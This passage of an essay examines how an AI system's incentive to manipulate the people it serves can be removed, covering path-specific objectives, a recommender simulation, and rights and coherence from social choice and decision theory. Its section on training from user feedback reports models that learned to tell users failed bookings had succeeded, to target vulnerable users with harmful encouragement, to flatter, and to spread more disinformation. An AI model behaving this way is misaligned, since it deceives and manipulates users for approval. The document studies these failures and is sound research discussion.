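The agent needs a separate reward for helping, which it can't increase by changing the person. Everitt and colleagues had already suggested one for recommenders. The designer rewards the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, rather than for actual clicks. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, but it still gains by finding posts that he would like as he is. The model's predictions must not reflect the effect of earlier posts on the user, so they suggest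 training it to predict clicks on each post offered alone. Similarly, Ana might get a reward of 0.3 for telling Ben whatever he would have wanted to know, judged by his preferences before they spoke. Informing him then scores 0.8, against 0.6 for silence and 0.5 for concealment.

### Not intending an effect and preventing it

An agent with no incentive to change Ben's choice is different from an agent that tries to keep it unchanged. Suppose Ben's brother calls and argues for the city, and the chance that Ben will go there rises from 30% to 60%. If Ana's aim is to keep the chance at 30%, she now has to dissuade Ben, and the most effective way may be to invent a drawback. Her goal is still about Ben, and the diagram has a path from her words through his choice to that goal. If she simply has no incentive to influence his choice, she has no reason to interfere with what his brother tells him.

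Several proposals for safer AI systems penalise an agent for changing its surroundings, and Farquhar and colleagues distinguish their method from these. The distinction matters more for people than for objects, because an agent that prevents every change does a vase no harm but would be intolerable to a person who is growing up or changing his mind.

An agent can also have a large effect on someone without intending it. Suppose Ana likes talking about her own life in the city, and an evening of this is worth a net 0.2 to her. With Ben's chance of moving held at 30% in her calculation, talking scores 0.8 and silence 0.6, so she talks. If her stories raise the real chance to 80%, that effect played no part in her decision, but it could still be the largest influence anyone has on his career.

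### An experiment with simulated readers

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation that David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike had built to study recommenders. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the simulation draws some users, the recommender picks an article type for each, and each user clicks with a probability that depends on their preferences. Users who click become more loyal, so the simulation draws them more often. All users become slightly more interested in the type they were shown. The researchers trained a population of small neural networks for 2,000 steps, and every ten steps they replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. They repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

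They treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a service may earn loyalty by being good. They then changed the score used to choose which recommenders to copy, so that it no longer counted gains from shifting preferences. One version held preferences at their starting values. Another used the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations, and a third assumed that each user would come to like his favourite type a little more at every step.

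All three versions slowed the drift in preferences compared with the ordinary recommender, and the one based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and the extra calculation added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted. They drifted somewhat even when a recommender chose articles at random, because users came to like what they saw.

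An earlier remedy, used by Krueger and his co-authors, was to move recommenders between groups of users so that none could benefit from the tastes it had shaped. In the new tests, this slowed the drift at first but led to more of it by the end, because the swapping made the recommenders more accurate, and an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same things. Much of the drift in this simulation therefore came from accuracy, and changing the recommenders' incentives will not remove it.

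The simulation was built so that exposure always strengthens a taste, but real readers also get bored. It shows that the method removes the part of the drift caused by the incentive, though not how large that part is outside the simulation.

### Choosing the default, and estimating it

The choice of default looks like a moral one, since silence would be a strange default for a doctor whose patient is waiting for a diagnosis. In Ana's case, though, it matters less than one would expect. If we make frankness the default, the fixed chance of the city rises to 50%, and her scores become 1.0 for silence and 0.9 for either kind of talk. She still says nothing, because the default is used to score Ben's choice and does not oblige her to be frank.

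The default does matter when she has to prepare for what Ben will do. Suppose reserving a room for him in the city costs her 0.8, and the room is worth 2 to her if he comes. With silence as the default, she expects to get 0.6 back and doesn't reserve it, but with frankness as the default, she expects 1.0 and reserves it. If a rule obliged her to inform Ben while her score still assumed silence, she would plan as if she hadn't told him, and would correct this only after seeing his decision.

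Farquhar and colleagues prefer to derive the default from a policy the designer trusts, if a simulator can show where that policy would lead. Otherwise they suggest assuming a natural course of change, or no change. Whichever the designer picks, the default must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the agent is considering, or the incentive returns.

Estimating that value is harder. Ana could learn from many similar friends how often people choose the city when nobody talks to them. But suppose her first move is to find a flat there, which saves her trouble later and makes Ben more likely to come. To score this move, she needs to know her payoff in a situation where the flat saves her trouble but Ben decides as if she hadn't found it. No experiment can produce that situation. Farquhar and colleagues accept that, beyond single-step effects, experiments can't identify what the method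 needs without further assumptions. A simulator can compute that payoff, but the answer depends on how well the simulator models Ben.

Instability is the most serious difficulty, because it remains even if the designer gets the diagram, the default and the estimates right. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user who would be radicalised by the content he finds most interesting. A system that aims only to interest him will radicalise him without any incentive to do so. They hypothesise that political beliefs are fairly stable, since people are already exposed to many different influences. That assumption seems less safe for someone who spends hours a day with a single source. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes language models as often influencing opinion unintentionally, in a loop where users and models shape one another. It adds that such influence need not be harmful or irreversible,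 but removing the incentive doesn't determine whether it is.

### Systems that learn from people's approval

Many developers now train conversational systems partly on users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up. This creates a path from the system's reply, through the user's beliefs and feelings, to the reward. By the graphical test, the system can then have a control incentive over those beliefs and feelings.

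Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration with small language models and simulated users. When its booking tool failed, a booking assistant learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and rated it well. In a therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the model learned to recognise those users and give it to them while treating the others properly. The researchers then had a second model filter out conversations that it judged harmful. The booking assistant stopped lying and began talking users out of booking, much as Ana rearranged her facts when she could no longer hide one. Models that wrote out their reasoning nearly always justified the harmful replies as serving the user's well-being, though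 such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

These users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledged that some of the feedback was unrealistic. Evidence from real users came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The model became noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people at the expense of good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new reward, together with other changes, probably weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had found the model slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, partly because the users who tried it liked it. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

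In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot to attract heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety and varied the weight on Love. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further at the larger weight. When optimised too hard for Love, the model began ending messages with affectionate goodbyes, because users often give a heart as they leave.

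Training a model to win an audience's approval can make it less honest, though it doesn't always. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and readers. After training, one model's social media posts won about 57.5% of comparisons with those of its untrained version, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. False claims also increased in most of the other tests, despite instructions to be truthful. The other model's social media posts became more popular too, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

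In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, value judgements that weren't really their own, or actions at odds with their values. Distorted beliefs were the most common problem, but severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, users gave higher than average approval to those with moderate or severe potential for any of these effects. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and regretted it, and one complained that "it wasn't me". A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies did not reliably give lower scores to conversations with potential for these effects.

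Sharma and colleagues leave open whether the ratings came from users who were misled or from users who wanted someone else to decide. Either way, a system rewarded for ratings has no incentive to return the decision to the user.

Some developers have responded by weakening the link between users' reactions and the model's reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chatbot in commercial use, reports that predictions of users' thumbs-up were unsuitable as a direct training reward, partly because people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and flattery. The developers now use the predictions only as extra scores for ranking possible replies. This reduces the incentive to steer users but doesn't remove it, because training still favours replies partly by the reaction they are likely to get.

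Taking the user out of the loop would cut the path, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the problem to the optimisation of preferences itself, and a preference for agreeable answers can remain in the reward even when no live user supplies it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), an automated judge scored replies against written standards. When those standards expressed supportiveness as validation or deference, training could amplify them into agreement-seeking behaviour, even though the judge had no feelings to exploit. A frozen model of a user who likes praise would likewise reward the system for praising him, though it would give the system no incentive to make him vainer.

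So a path-specific objective could remove the reward for changing a user while still rewarding the agent for pandering to him as he already is. It could also remove the reward for the booking assistant's lie, if the designer scored each reply as though the user knew whether the booking had gone through. But the designer can't hold all of a user's beliefs fixed, because a tutor that gained nothing from changing its pupil's beliefs would have no reason to teach him.

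## Which of a person's affairs should others leave to them?

Almost anything Ana does affects Ben at least a little, whether she moves house, sells him her car or recommends a film. A rule against affecting him at all would forbid almost everything she does, so restraint has to be limited to certain matters. Ben's protected domain is the set of matters he is entitled to settle without other people's preferences deciding them, and anyone who favours restraint has to explain what belongs in it.

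Some choices seem clearly a person's own. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) says that society should let someone who prefers pink walls to white have them, even if most people would rather see the walls white, and should let them sleep on their back or belly as they like. But he also proves that protecting even a very small set of such choices can conflict with the Pareto principle, which requires society to prefer one outcome to another whenever everyone in it does.

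### The prude, the lewd and the book

Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude thinks the book is filthy and would prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would get even more enjoyment from making Prude read it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
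|---|---|---|---|
| Prude's ranking | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd's ranking | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each of them has the right to decide whether he himself reads the book. The choice between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it is then up to Lewd, and the choice between Prude reading it and nobody reading it is up to Prude. They also agree on something, because both would rather Prude read it than Lewd. Society's ranking must therefore include all of these:

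Lewd reads it > nobody reads it (Lewd's right)

Nobody reads it > Prude reads it (Prude's right)

Prude reads it > Lewd reads it (both prefer this)

The ranking goes round in a circle, so whichever outcome society picks, it ranks another one higher.

The theorem rests on four assumptions. Society's method of ranking outcomes must work for any preferences people might have and obey the Pareto principle. At least two people must each have a pair of outcomes for which their own preference decides the social ranking. And the social ranking must not contain a cycle. Sen doesn't assume that anyone can compare Prude's satisfaction with Lewd's or add them together. So the conflict arises even for a planner who would never sacrifice one person to another, and who overrides people's rights only when all of them prefer the result.

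The conflict comes from what Prude and Lewd want for each other. Julian Blau proved in 1975 that it can arise only if people have such "nosy" preferences. If we ignore these preferences, as Chappell recommends, we are left with Prude's wish not to read the book and Lewd's wish to read it, so Lewd reads it. But then we give up the general Pareto principle, because we overrule a preference they share. Sen accepted that people with liberal values may have to give up that principle. He also suggested that liberty may depend less on rules for ranking outcomes than on people learning to respect each other's personal choices.

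### Rights as moves

Robert Nozick replied in 1974 that rights limit what society can rank, rather than being part of the ranking. People first exercise their rights, which fixes some features of the world, and society then ranks only the outcomes that are still possible. Lewd decides to read the book and Prude decides not to. That leaves society nothing to rank, so the preference they share has no effect. This fits Nozick's view of rights as side constraints rather than goals to promote.

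Nozick's reply means that Ana can rank flats, trains and leaving presents once Ben has chosen his job, but the job itself is not hers to rank. His reply holds fixed whatever Ben actually chooses. This differs slightly from the path-specific objective, which held fixed what Ben would have chosen if Ana had said nothing.

Robert Sugden, and later Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura, made this idea precise with game forms. A game form lists the moves open to each person and the outcome of every combination, but not anyone's preferences. On this account, a right is a set of moves a person may make, together with limits on how others may respond.

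Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, use an example with shirts to show how this differs from Sen's account. Two men each own a white shirt and a blue one, and each may wear whichever he likes. They dress at the same time, and neither knows anything about the other's preferences. Their rankings, with the first man's shirt named first, are:

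| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | white, white | blue, blue | white, blue | blue, white |
| Second man | white, blue | blue, white | white, white | blue, blue |

The first man wants their shirts to match and the second wants them to differ. Suppose both are cautious and choose the shirt whose worst result is least bad, so both wear white. The second man would have preferred to wear blue next to the first man's white, an outcome that differs from the actual one only in his own shirt. If his right gives him the last word between these two outcomes, as Sen's definition requires, society has violated it. But nobody interfered with his choice, and he just guessed badly. If both men had been bold and chosen the shirt with the best possible result, the second would have worn blue and got his favourite outcome. Their rights and preferences are the same in both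 cases, so we can't compare the outcome with their preferences to tell whether society has respected those rights.

Pattanaik and Xu also point out that a single book is an odd example of a private matter, because someone has to decide who gets it. We can avoid this by giving Prude and Lewd each a copy. The numbers below are utilities that fit their original rankings, with Prude's first.

| | Lewd reads | Lewd doesn't read |
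|---|---|---|
| Prude reads | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Prude doesn't read | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

Whatever the other does, Prude is better off by 1 if he doesn't read, and Lewd is better off by 1 if he does. So Lewd reads, Prude doesn't, and each gets 1 when they could each have had 2, which means that the game form removes the contradiction but the outcome is still inefficient.

How much this matters depends on whether nosy preferences should count. If they shouldn't, nobody has lost anything, since each man is doing what he wants with his own evening. The 1.6 units of welfare that Ana gives up by being honest are a different kind of loss because, if her ratings are right, they are part of Ben's own good. But she can't use the Pareto principle to justify deceiving him unless he would also prefer to be deceived.

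### Trading rights away

Prude and Lewd could both do better by signing a contract in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. Allan Gibbard defended such deals in 1974, arguing that a person's rights are "his to use or bargain away as he sees fit" (quoted in McQuillin and Sugden, 2009, *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights*). The contract gives each man 2, but each could then get 3 by secretly breaking it. Enforcing it would mean checking what two adults read at home, which is an unattractive way to protect their liberty.

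Trading also favours people who have more to offer. McQuillin and Sugden adapt an example from Friedrich Hayek, in which the only employer in a mining town wants her workers to attend her church. They compare two sets of rules. Under the first, the employment contract specifies whether the worker attends, and he can't change this later without her consent. Under the second, he decides whether to attend even while she employs him, and she can't end his contract without his agreement. His religious freedom is alienable under the first set and inalienable under the second.

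A standard way to describe rights is to list the outcomes that each person or group has the power to secure. McQuillin and Sugden show that this list is the same under both sets of rules. The worker can stay unemployed and choose whether to attend church, the owner can refuse to hire him, and together they can bring about any combination of work and church attendance. The rules differ in the power the worker keeps after he and the owner have agreed.

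McQuillin and Sugden don't decide which rules are more liberal, but the difference matters for restraint. An owner who uses wages to get her workers to attend church is optimising over their churchgoing, even if she never lies to them and they all sign willingly. Inalienable rights make this harder, but they can also prevent deals that both sides want. Suppose a worker would happily attend for an extra 10 a week and the owner would pay 30. He can still go to church, but he can't bind himself to keep going, so she has little reason to raise his wages.

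Of these accounts, the game form seems to best capture what it means not to optimise over someone. It makes Nozick's idea exact, and it lets us recognise Ben's choice as his without asking how good the result is. It also allows Gibbard's trades, as long as people are really free to refuse them. But a game form defines only the scope of restraint. Prude would be within his rights to borrow the only copy of the book and leave it on a shelf, even if he did so purely to stop Lewd from reading it.

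Pattanaik and Xu raise a related problem about motives. An employer may dismiss a worker for many reasons, but his right to practise his religion means that she must not dismiss him for practising it. The same dismissal may or may not violate this right, depending on her reason, and a game form doesn't represent reasons. Other rights don't depend on motives, such as the right not to be arrested without a proper warrant. Ben's claim that Ana should not lie to him is like the right about warrants, but his claim that she should not choose her words to steer him is like the right about religion, because it depends on her reason for choosing them.

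### A fallback that the other side can't touch

The game form doesn't specify which moves should belong to whom. In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch suggests that part of the answer is already present in the structure of living things. He uses "boundary" for whatever physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard or a national border. He thinks these are more than conventions, and that bargaining theory needs them.

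In game theory, when people can make commitments or meet repeatedly, a very wide range of outcomes is usually stable. Bargaining theory offers ways to select one. John Nash's method, the best known, picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if talks fail.

Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 10 units of money, and each person's utility equals the amount they receive. If both get nothing when they fail to agree, and Ana's share is a, the Nash solution maximises

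a × (10 − a)

This is greatest at a = 5, so they get 5 each. Now suppose Ana can costlessly make Ben's fallback worse, perhaps by spreading a rumour that would lose him 4. His gain from agreeing is then 10 − a + 4, and the solution maximises

a × (14 − a)

This is greatest at a = 7, so Ana gets 7 and Ben gets 3. She gains 2 without spreading the rumour, as long as he believes she would. Each unit by which she lowers his fallback moves half a unit of the money to her. If spreading the rumour would also cost her 4, the division would return to 5 and 5.

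Nash recognised in 1953 that people can affect each other's fallbacks in this way. Critch gives the example of a business negotiation in which one side makes an unacceptable threat and the other calls the police instead of just going home. He concludes that treating a fallback as fixed makes sense only if something protects it, as a home does for many people. Norms such as minding one's own business and not threatening people make bargaining simpler, because each side knows what the other can walk away to. If no physical barrier or existing norm protects the fallback, Critch suggests asking which boundaries the parties would have agreed to respect before they knew their positions.

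This gives restraint a definite target. Ana may bargain as hard as she likes over the 10, but she leaves alone what Ben has if they don't agree. But this doesn't ensure a fair bargain. If Ben's fallback was already −4 because he was in debt, leaving it alone would preserve the division of 7 and 3. Hayek's mine owner, too, may not have worsened her workers' alternatives, since the town may never have had another employer.

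In the discussion of Critch's post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that people can also bargain over fallbacks. If a bargain would violate someone's boundary, the encounter escalates towards conflict, and the parties may then bargain again from tighter and less comfortable boundaries, so a protected fallback is not necessarily final.

Critch mentions a rival method, the "coco" solution, which doesn't need a fixed disagreement point but does need utility that people can transfer to each other. John Wentworth replied that money can serve this purpose if the stakes are small, and Daniel Kokotajlo answered that the stakes aren't small in the games that matter most. With Ana's numbers the coco solution also gives 7 and 3, because it rewards each side for the harm it could do to the other. It therefore takes threats into account but still leaves people a reason to make them.

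### Defining a boundary, and testing it with a lie

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Critch defines a boundary as an approximate directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates one part of a system from the rest, so that once we know the state of the blanket, we learn nothing more about the inside by observing the outside.

Critch divides the world at each moment into an environment E, the inside of a living system V, and a boundary with two parts. The boundary is a directed blanket because the system acts on the environment through the active part A, and the environment acts on the system through the passive part P. For Ben, V includes his thoughts, A his voice and hands, and P his eyes and ears. The inside and the boundary must also make decisions that keep this arrangement going, so the definition applies to something that maintains itself.

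Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the inward leak, or infiltration, at time t as

I( V and A at t+1 ; E at t | V, A and P at t )

The letter I stands for mutual information, the number of bits we learn about one thing by observing another. Infiltration is how much we learn about Ben's next thoughts and actions by observing the environment, beyond what we could predict from his present state and what his senses are receiving. Critch combines these figures over time, for instance by averaging, and measures the outward leak in a similar way. A perfect boundary would have no leak in either direction.

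We can test this on Ana, again with an even chance that the city job has a serious drawback. If Ben believes her, his belief carries one bit of information about the job when she always tells the truth, and none when she always denies the drawback. But in both cases he hears her words through his ears. Once we know what he heard and what he was already thinking, knowing the facts about the job doesn't help us predict what he will think next, so infiltration is zero whether Ana lies or not.

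Critch also distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. Two single-celled organisms may open their membranes to exchange DNA, and neither violates the other's boundary if each opens up according to its own way of making decisions. This distinction explains why a surgeon may operate on Ben with his consent, but it doesn't rule out Ana's lie. Critch's formal decision rule describes what a system will do given its internal state and what it senses. Ben trusts his friend Ana, so his rule predicts that he will believe her.

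A causal boundary therefore protects Ben's thinking from direct interference, such as an electrode in his brain, but not from false information. To forbid the lie, we need a separate rule about what people may send through the channels others leave open. Critch's informal examples go further than his definition. In one, a man has violent thoughts about a friend and keeps them to himself so the friend doesn't feel threatened. If he had spoken, the threat would have entered through the friend's ears like any other remark.

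Critch prefers this kind of definition mainly because people can describe boundaries in terms of information and causation without first agreeing about what anyone wants. He speculates that strangers with very different aims might therefore settle on respect for boundaries as a shared norm. That is an advantage when two parties don't understand each other's values. But an outsider who measured only infiltration could watch Ana deceive Ben for years and find nothing wrong.

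Other readers questioned the definition itself. Scott Garrabrant, whose work on modelling agents resembles Critch's, agreed that boundaries matter for bargaining but doubted that they divide neatly into active and passive parts, because both the inside and the outside may control some features, and neither may control others. Critch replied that one could assign each feature to whichever side controls it more. A later critic observed that the measure depends on which histories of the world we consider. A weak barrier may show no leak if nothing in those histories tests it, so we need to know what would happen if someone attacked it.

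Another commenter objected to starting from boundaries. He compared them to cars, which are so useful that people might forget to get out of them, and he worried that emphasizing boundaries too much leads to loneliness. Boundaries also change during a life, since a baby starts inside its mother and gains them over many years, and a dying person may gradually lose the ability to maintain them. He suggested asking which boundaries would serve people in their situation instead of taking boundaries as given.

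His last example was two people locked in a tiny closet, who can't keep any personal space but still have to get along. Someone replied that personal space isn't a boundary in Critch's sense, because boundaries aren't something people set. Even so, the closet is a hard case for Critch's account of bargaining, since neither person can leave if they disagree.

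## Are the preferences of a restrained agent coherent?

Ana may hold back by refusing certain acts outright, leaving some decisions to Ben, or declining to judge which life would be better for him. Each time, she passes up something that seems to get her more of what she wants, so we may suspect that her preferences are incoherent. To test this, decision theorists look for an axiom that she breaks, and then for a series of offers that would leave her worse off for breaking it.

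Ana's own payoffs are still 0.6 for saying nothing, 0.9 for informing Ben fully, 1.3 for telling him everything while obscuring the drawback with talk of the salary, and 1.7 for hiding the drawback.

### The axioms in full

Write X ≽ Y if Ana ranks X at least as high as Y, and X ≻ Y if she strictly prefers X. A lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise is pX + (1 − p)Z. The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). For all lotteries X, Y and Z:

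Completeness: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X

Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z

Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for every p between 0 and 1

Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are p and q between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z

Here "between" excludes 0 and 1 themselves.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not restrict what the preferences are about, and it contains nothing about losing money or being exploited. Showing that someone who breaks an axiom is making a mistake requires a further argument, usually the money pump.

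### How a cycle costs money

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson begins *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a job candidate in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, which is less prestigious and pays only a little more. For the same reason, he prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because $1,000 more in pay is enough to matter. The dean charges him $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant post, $20 to swap that for the associate post, and $20 to swap back to the full professorship. The candidate ends up with his original offer and $60 less.

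If he knows the dean's plan, he can escape. He sees that the associate post would only lead him to buy back the full professorship, so he takes the assistant post and stops there.

Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to make no further offers, which would leave the candidate with his full professorship. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer to exchange the full professorship for the associate post, and if he refuses that too, for the assistant post. The candidate knows this and reasons backwards. He would accept the last offer and take the assistant post. The second offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and he would take the associate post. That makes the first offer a choice between the full professorship less $20 and the associate post, so he pays, even though he could have kept the full professorship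 for nothing by refusing all three offers.

Few people will ever meet such a dean, but Gustafsson thinks a possible one is enough, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet. The argument is about the structure of the candidate's preferences and includes no estimate of how much the candidate will lose in practice by having them.

### A list of forbidden acts

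Suppose Ana never lies to Ben, however much she would gain by it, and otherwise chooses whatever scores highest. When she faces a series of offers, she rules out every course of action that would require her to lie, then chooses among the rest as a maximiser would if they were the only ones available. A maximiser who knows which offers are coming doesn't pay for something she could have kept. So the rule alone doesn't make Ana vulnerable to a money pump, as long as it always leaves her at least one permitted option.

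A restrained agent's preferences can still cost her money. Imagine a mother whose daughter turned twelve last week and now needs a train ticket. She could avoid the fare by lying about the girl's age, but she pays. In one sense she has paid for something she could have had free. But the railway hasn't exploited her, because the free journey was available only to someone willing to lie, and she would rather pay than be that person.

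A forgone gain is the difference between what Ana gets and what an agent without her rule would get. Ana is exploited only if she ends up worse off, by her own ranking, than if she had turned down the exploiter's offers. The two can look alike to an observer because someone else may profit in both cases. A man who won't drive on the Sabbath may pay for a hotel near his synagogue, but the hotel isn't exploiting him, because he prefers the room to the money.

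Gustafsson has a separate reason for not treating forgone gains as a sign of irrationality. Someone could face an endless series of offers, each of which adds a dollar to what they hold, but if they accept every one, they must return it all and pay a further sum. Wherever they stop, they could have had another dollar by stopping later. Anyone who prefers more money to less must therefore forgo a sure gain, even though that preference is not irrational.

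### The last apple

Some restraint depends on what else is available. In one of Sen's examples, a dinner guest takes an apple from a basket of two. If there is only one, he takes nothing, because he doesn't want to deprive anyone else of the last apple. So we can't say simply that he prefers an apple to no apple, or the reverse.

His choices break a condition that economists call contraction consistency, or Sen's alpha, which requires that someone who chooses an option from a larger set also choose it from any smaller set that contains it. The guest chooses the first apple when the options are the first apple, the second apple or nothing, but chooses nothing when the second apple is removed. *Optimization and Maximization*, a set of university lecture slides by Gray, gives a version with mangos and notes that choices reveal a single underlying ranking only if they satisfy alpha and a companion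 condition, beta. The guest's choices therefore violate a more basic condition than the four axioms, which assume that he has one ranking for all occasions.

Ana could have a rule like his and never use the most manipulative approach available. If she can say nothing, inform Ben fully or bury the drawback, she rules out burying it and informs him fully, for 0.9. If she can also lie by hiding the drawback, burying it is no longer the most manipulative approach, so she buries it, for 1.3. She would never tell the lie, but having the option makes her less honest.

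This also appears to make her exploitable. Suppose she can't hide the drawback because it is in the contract, and a clerk offers to lend her an altered copy for 0.2. She takes it, leaves it in her bag and gives Ben the talk about the salary. She ends up with 1.1, which is better than 0.9, but she could have given the same talk without paying the clerk and kept 1.3.

The polite guest might similarly slip out, buy a second apple, put it in the basket and then take one, and we would probably think him considerate. He has paid for an apple that was already in front of him, but he has also left one for somebody else, whereas Ana has bought nothing that anyone should want. Their choices follow the same pattern, so the difference must lie in their reasons.

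Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he adds that people may care about how a choice comes about, including who makes it. He thinks a theory of maximising can allow for this, but only with significant changes to the standard regularities of choice.

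Others keep the regularities and change how the options are described. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) mentions Sen's example of a modest person who won't take the largest piece of cake, and observes that redefining the alternatives can usually remove the dependence on context. The guest's options then include "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one", and he can rank these in the same order on every occasion.

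### Writing the restraint into the outcome

We can do the same for Ana's honesty by scoring each outcome on whether she deceived Ben, as well as on where he ends up and what she gains. If she subtracts 3 from every outcome in which she deceived him, the score for hiding the drawback falls from 1.7 to −1.3. Informing him scores 0.9, so she does that. Her preferences fit an expected utility function, so they satisfy all four axioms.

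Philosophers call this method consequentialising, because it turns a rule about acts into a ranking of consequences. James Dreier and Douglas Portmore have defended versions of it. Campbell Brown has argued that it doesn't work for some moral theories, such as those that allow situations in which every available act is wrong. A ranking of a finite number of options always has at least one at the top, so it can't represent such a situation.

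The penalty must also be specific to Ana. Hammerton (2017), in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, contrasts a rule that each agent must not kill innocent people with a rule that each must minimise the killing of innocent people. The second rule gives everyone the same aim, while the first gives each person a different one, as does a rule by which Ana avoids her own lies and Ben's sister avoids hers. Some philosophers find it implausible that an outcome could be worse from Ana's point of view than from the sister's merely because Ana told the lie. Hammerton replies that common-sense morality already commits us to such values.

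John Broome raised a more general worry, that the axioms exclude almost nothing if we may put anything we like into the description of an outcome. His best-known case, which Gustafsson also discusses, is a man who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. The cycle disappears if we distinguish staying at home when the alternative was Rome from staying at home when it was mountaineering, since only the second would make him a coward. But the dean's victim could protect himself in the same way, by saying that a full professorship he could have exchanged for an assistant post differs from one he couldn't.

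To stop this, Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. It is reasonable for a man to care whether he is a coward, but not to care, for its own sake, which other trip was on offer.

By that standard, Ana may distinguish outcomes in which she deceived Ben from outcomes in which she didn't, since people care about this and there seems to be no good reason they shouldn't. Likewise, the guest may care about leaving an apple. But if Ana cares only whether a worse trick was available, she has no such defence, and the clerk really has exploited her. The standard gives a sensible answer in each case, but it requires us to decide what a person may reasonably care about before we can say whether her preferences are coherent, which is close to what Sen said.

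In *Entscheidungstheorie und Ethik* (2005), the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin reaches a similar conclusion without counting the restraint among the consequences. In his example, a woman ranks three acts whose results are known with certainty. She likes the result of the first act best and the result of the third least, but the first act is theft, so she prefers the second act to the first. Her rankings of results and of acts are both transitive. The two rankings conflict only if we equate each act with its results, as standard decision theory does, and Nida-Rümelin finds it unacceptable to rule out her preferences by definition.

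Nida-Rümelin holds that someone who rationally follows such a rule still maximises subjective value, meaning the numbers that represent her preferences among acts. He denies that those numbers must measure how good she thinks the consequences are. This distinction also removes an apparent contradiction in Ana, who would like Ben to have a 90% chance of the city job but chooses the act that gives him 50%. The two attitudes are compatible because her wish is about how things turn out for Ben, while her choice reflects a preference about what she does to him.

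### A penalty that nothing outweighs

With a penalty of 3, Ana would still lie if lying gained her more than 3. Hiding the drawback instead of informing Ben raises the chance that he moves by 40 percentage points. If his move were worth 10 to her instead of 2, hiding the drawback would gain her 4 before the penalty, so she would lie. Nida-Rümelin accepts something like this about theft, which he thinks might be justified to avoid starving. Someone who wants a firmer rule may try a penalty that no gain can outweigh.

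One way to do this is to rank options lexically, as a dictionary orders words. Ana first compares the chances that she will mislead Ben, and considers her payoff only if those chances are equal. Take three outcomes in order of preference: Ben moves and she hasn't misled him, he stays and she hasn't misled him, and she has misled him. Continuity requires that she prefer some gamble between the best and the worst to the middle outcome. But every such gamble carries some chance of misleading him, so she rejects them all and breaks Continuity. Her preferences still satisfy the other three axioms.

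Gustafsson admits that he has only "almost" a money pump against such an agent. Suppose Ana has a one-in-a-million chance of misleading Ben through a careless phrase in a letter, and a proofreader offers to remove that risk for a fixed fee. She pays, and she would pay the same fee if the chance were one in a billion. This isn't pure exploitation, because she does reduce the risk of misleading Ben, but the fee needn't shrink however small the reduction becomes. If someone replies that avoiding deception is infinitely important to her, Gustafsson answers that she should then pay any finite amount for the same tiny reduction, which he calls fanatical.

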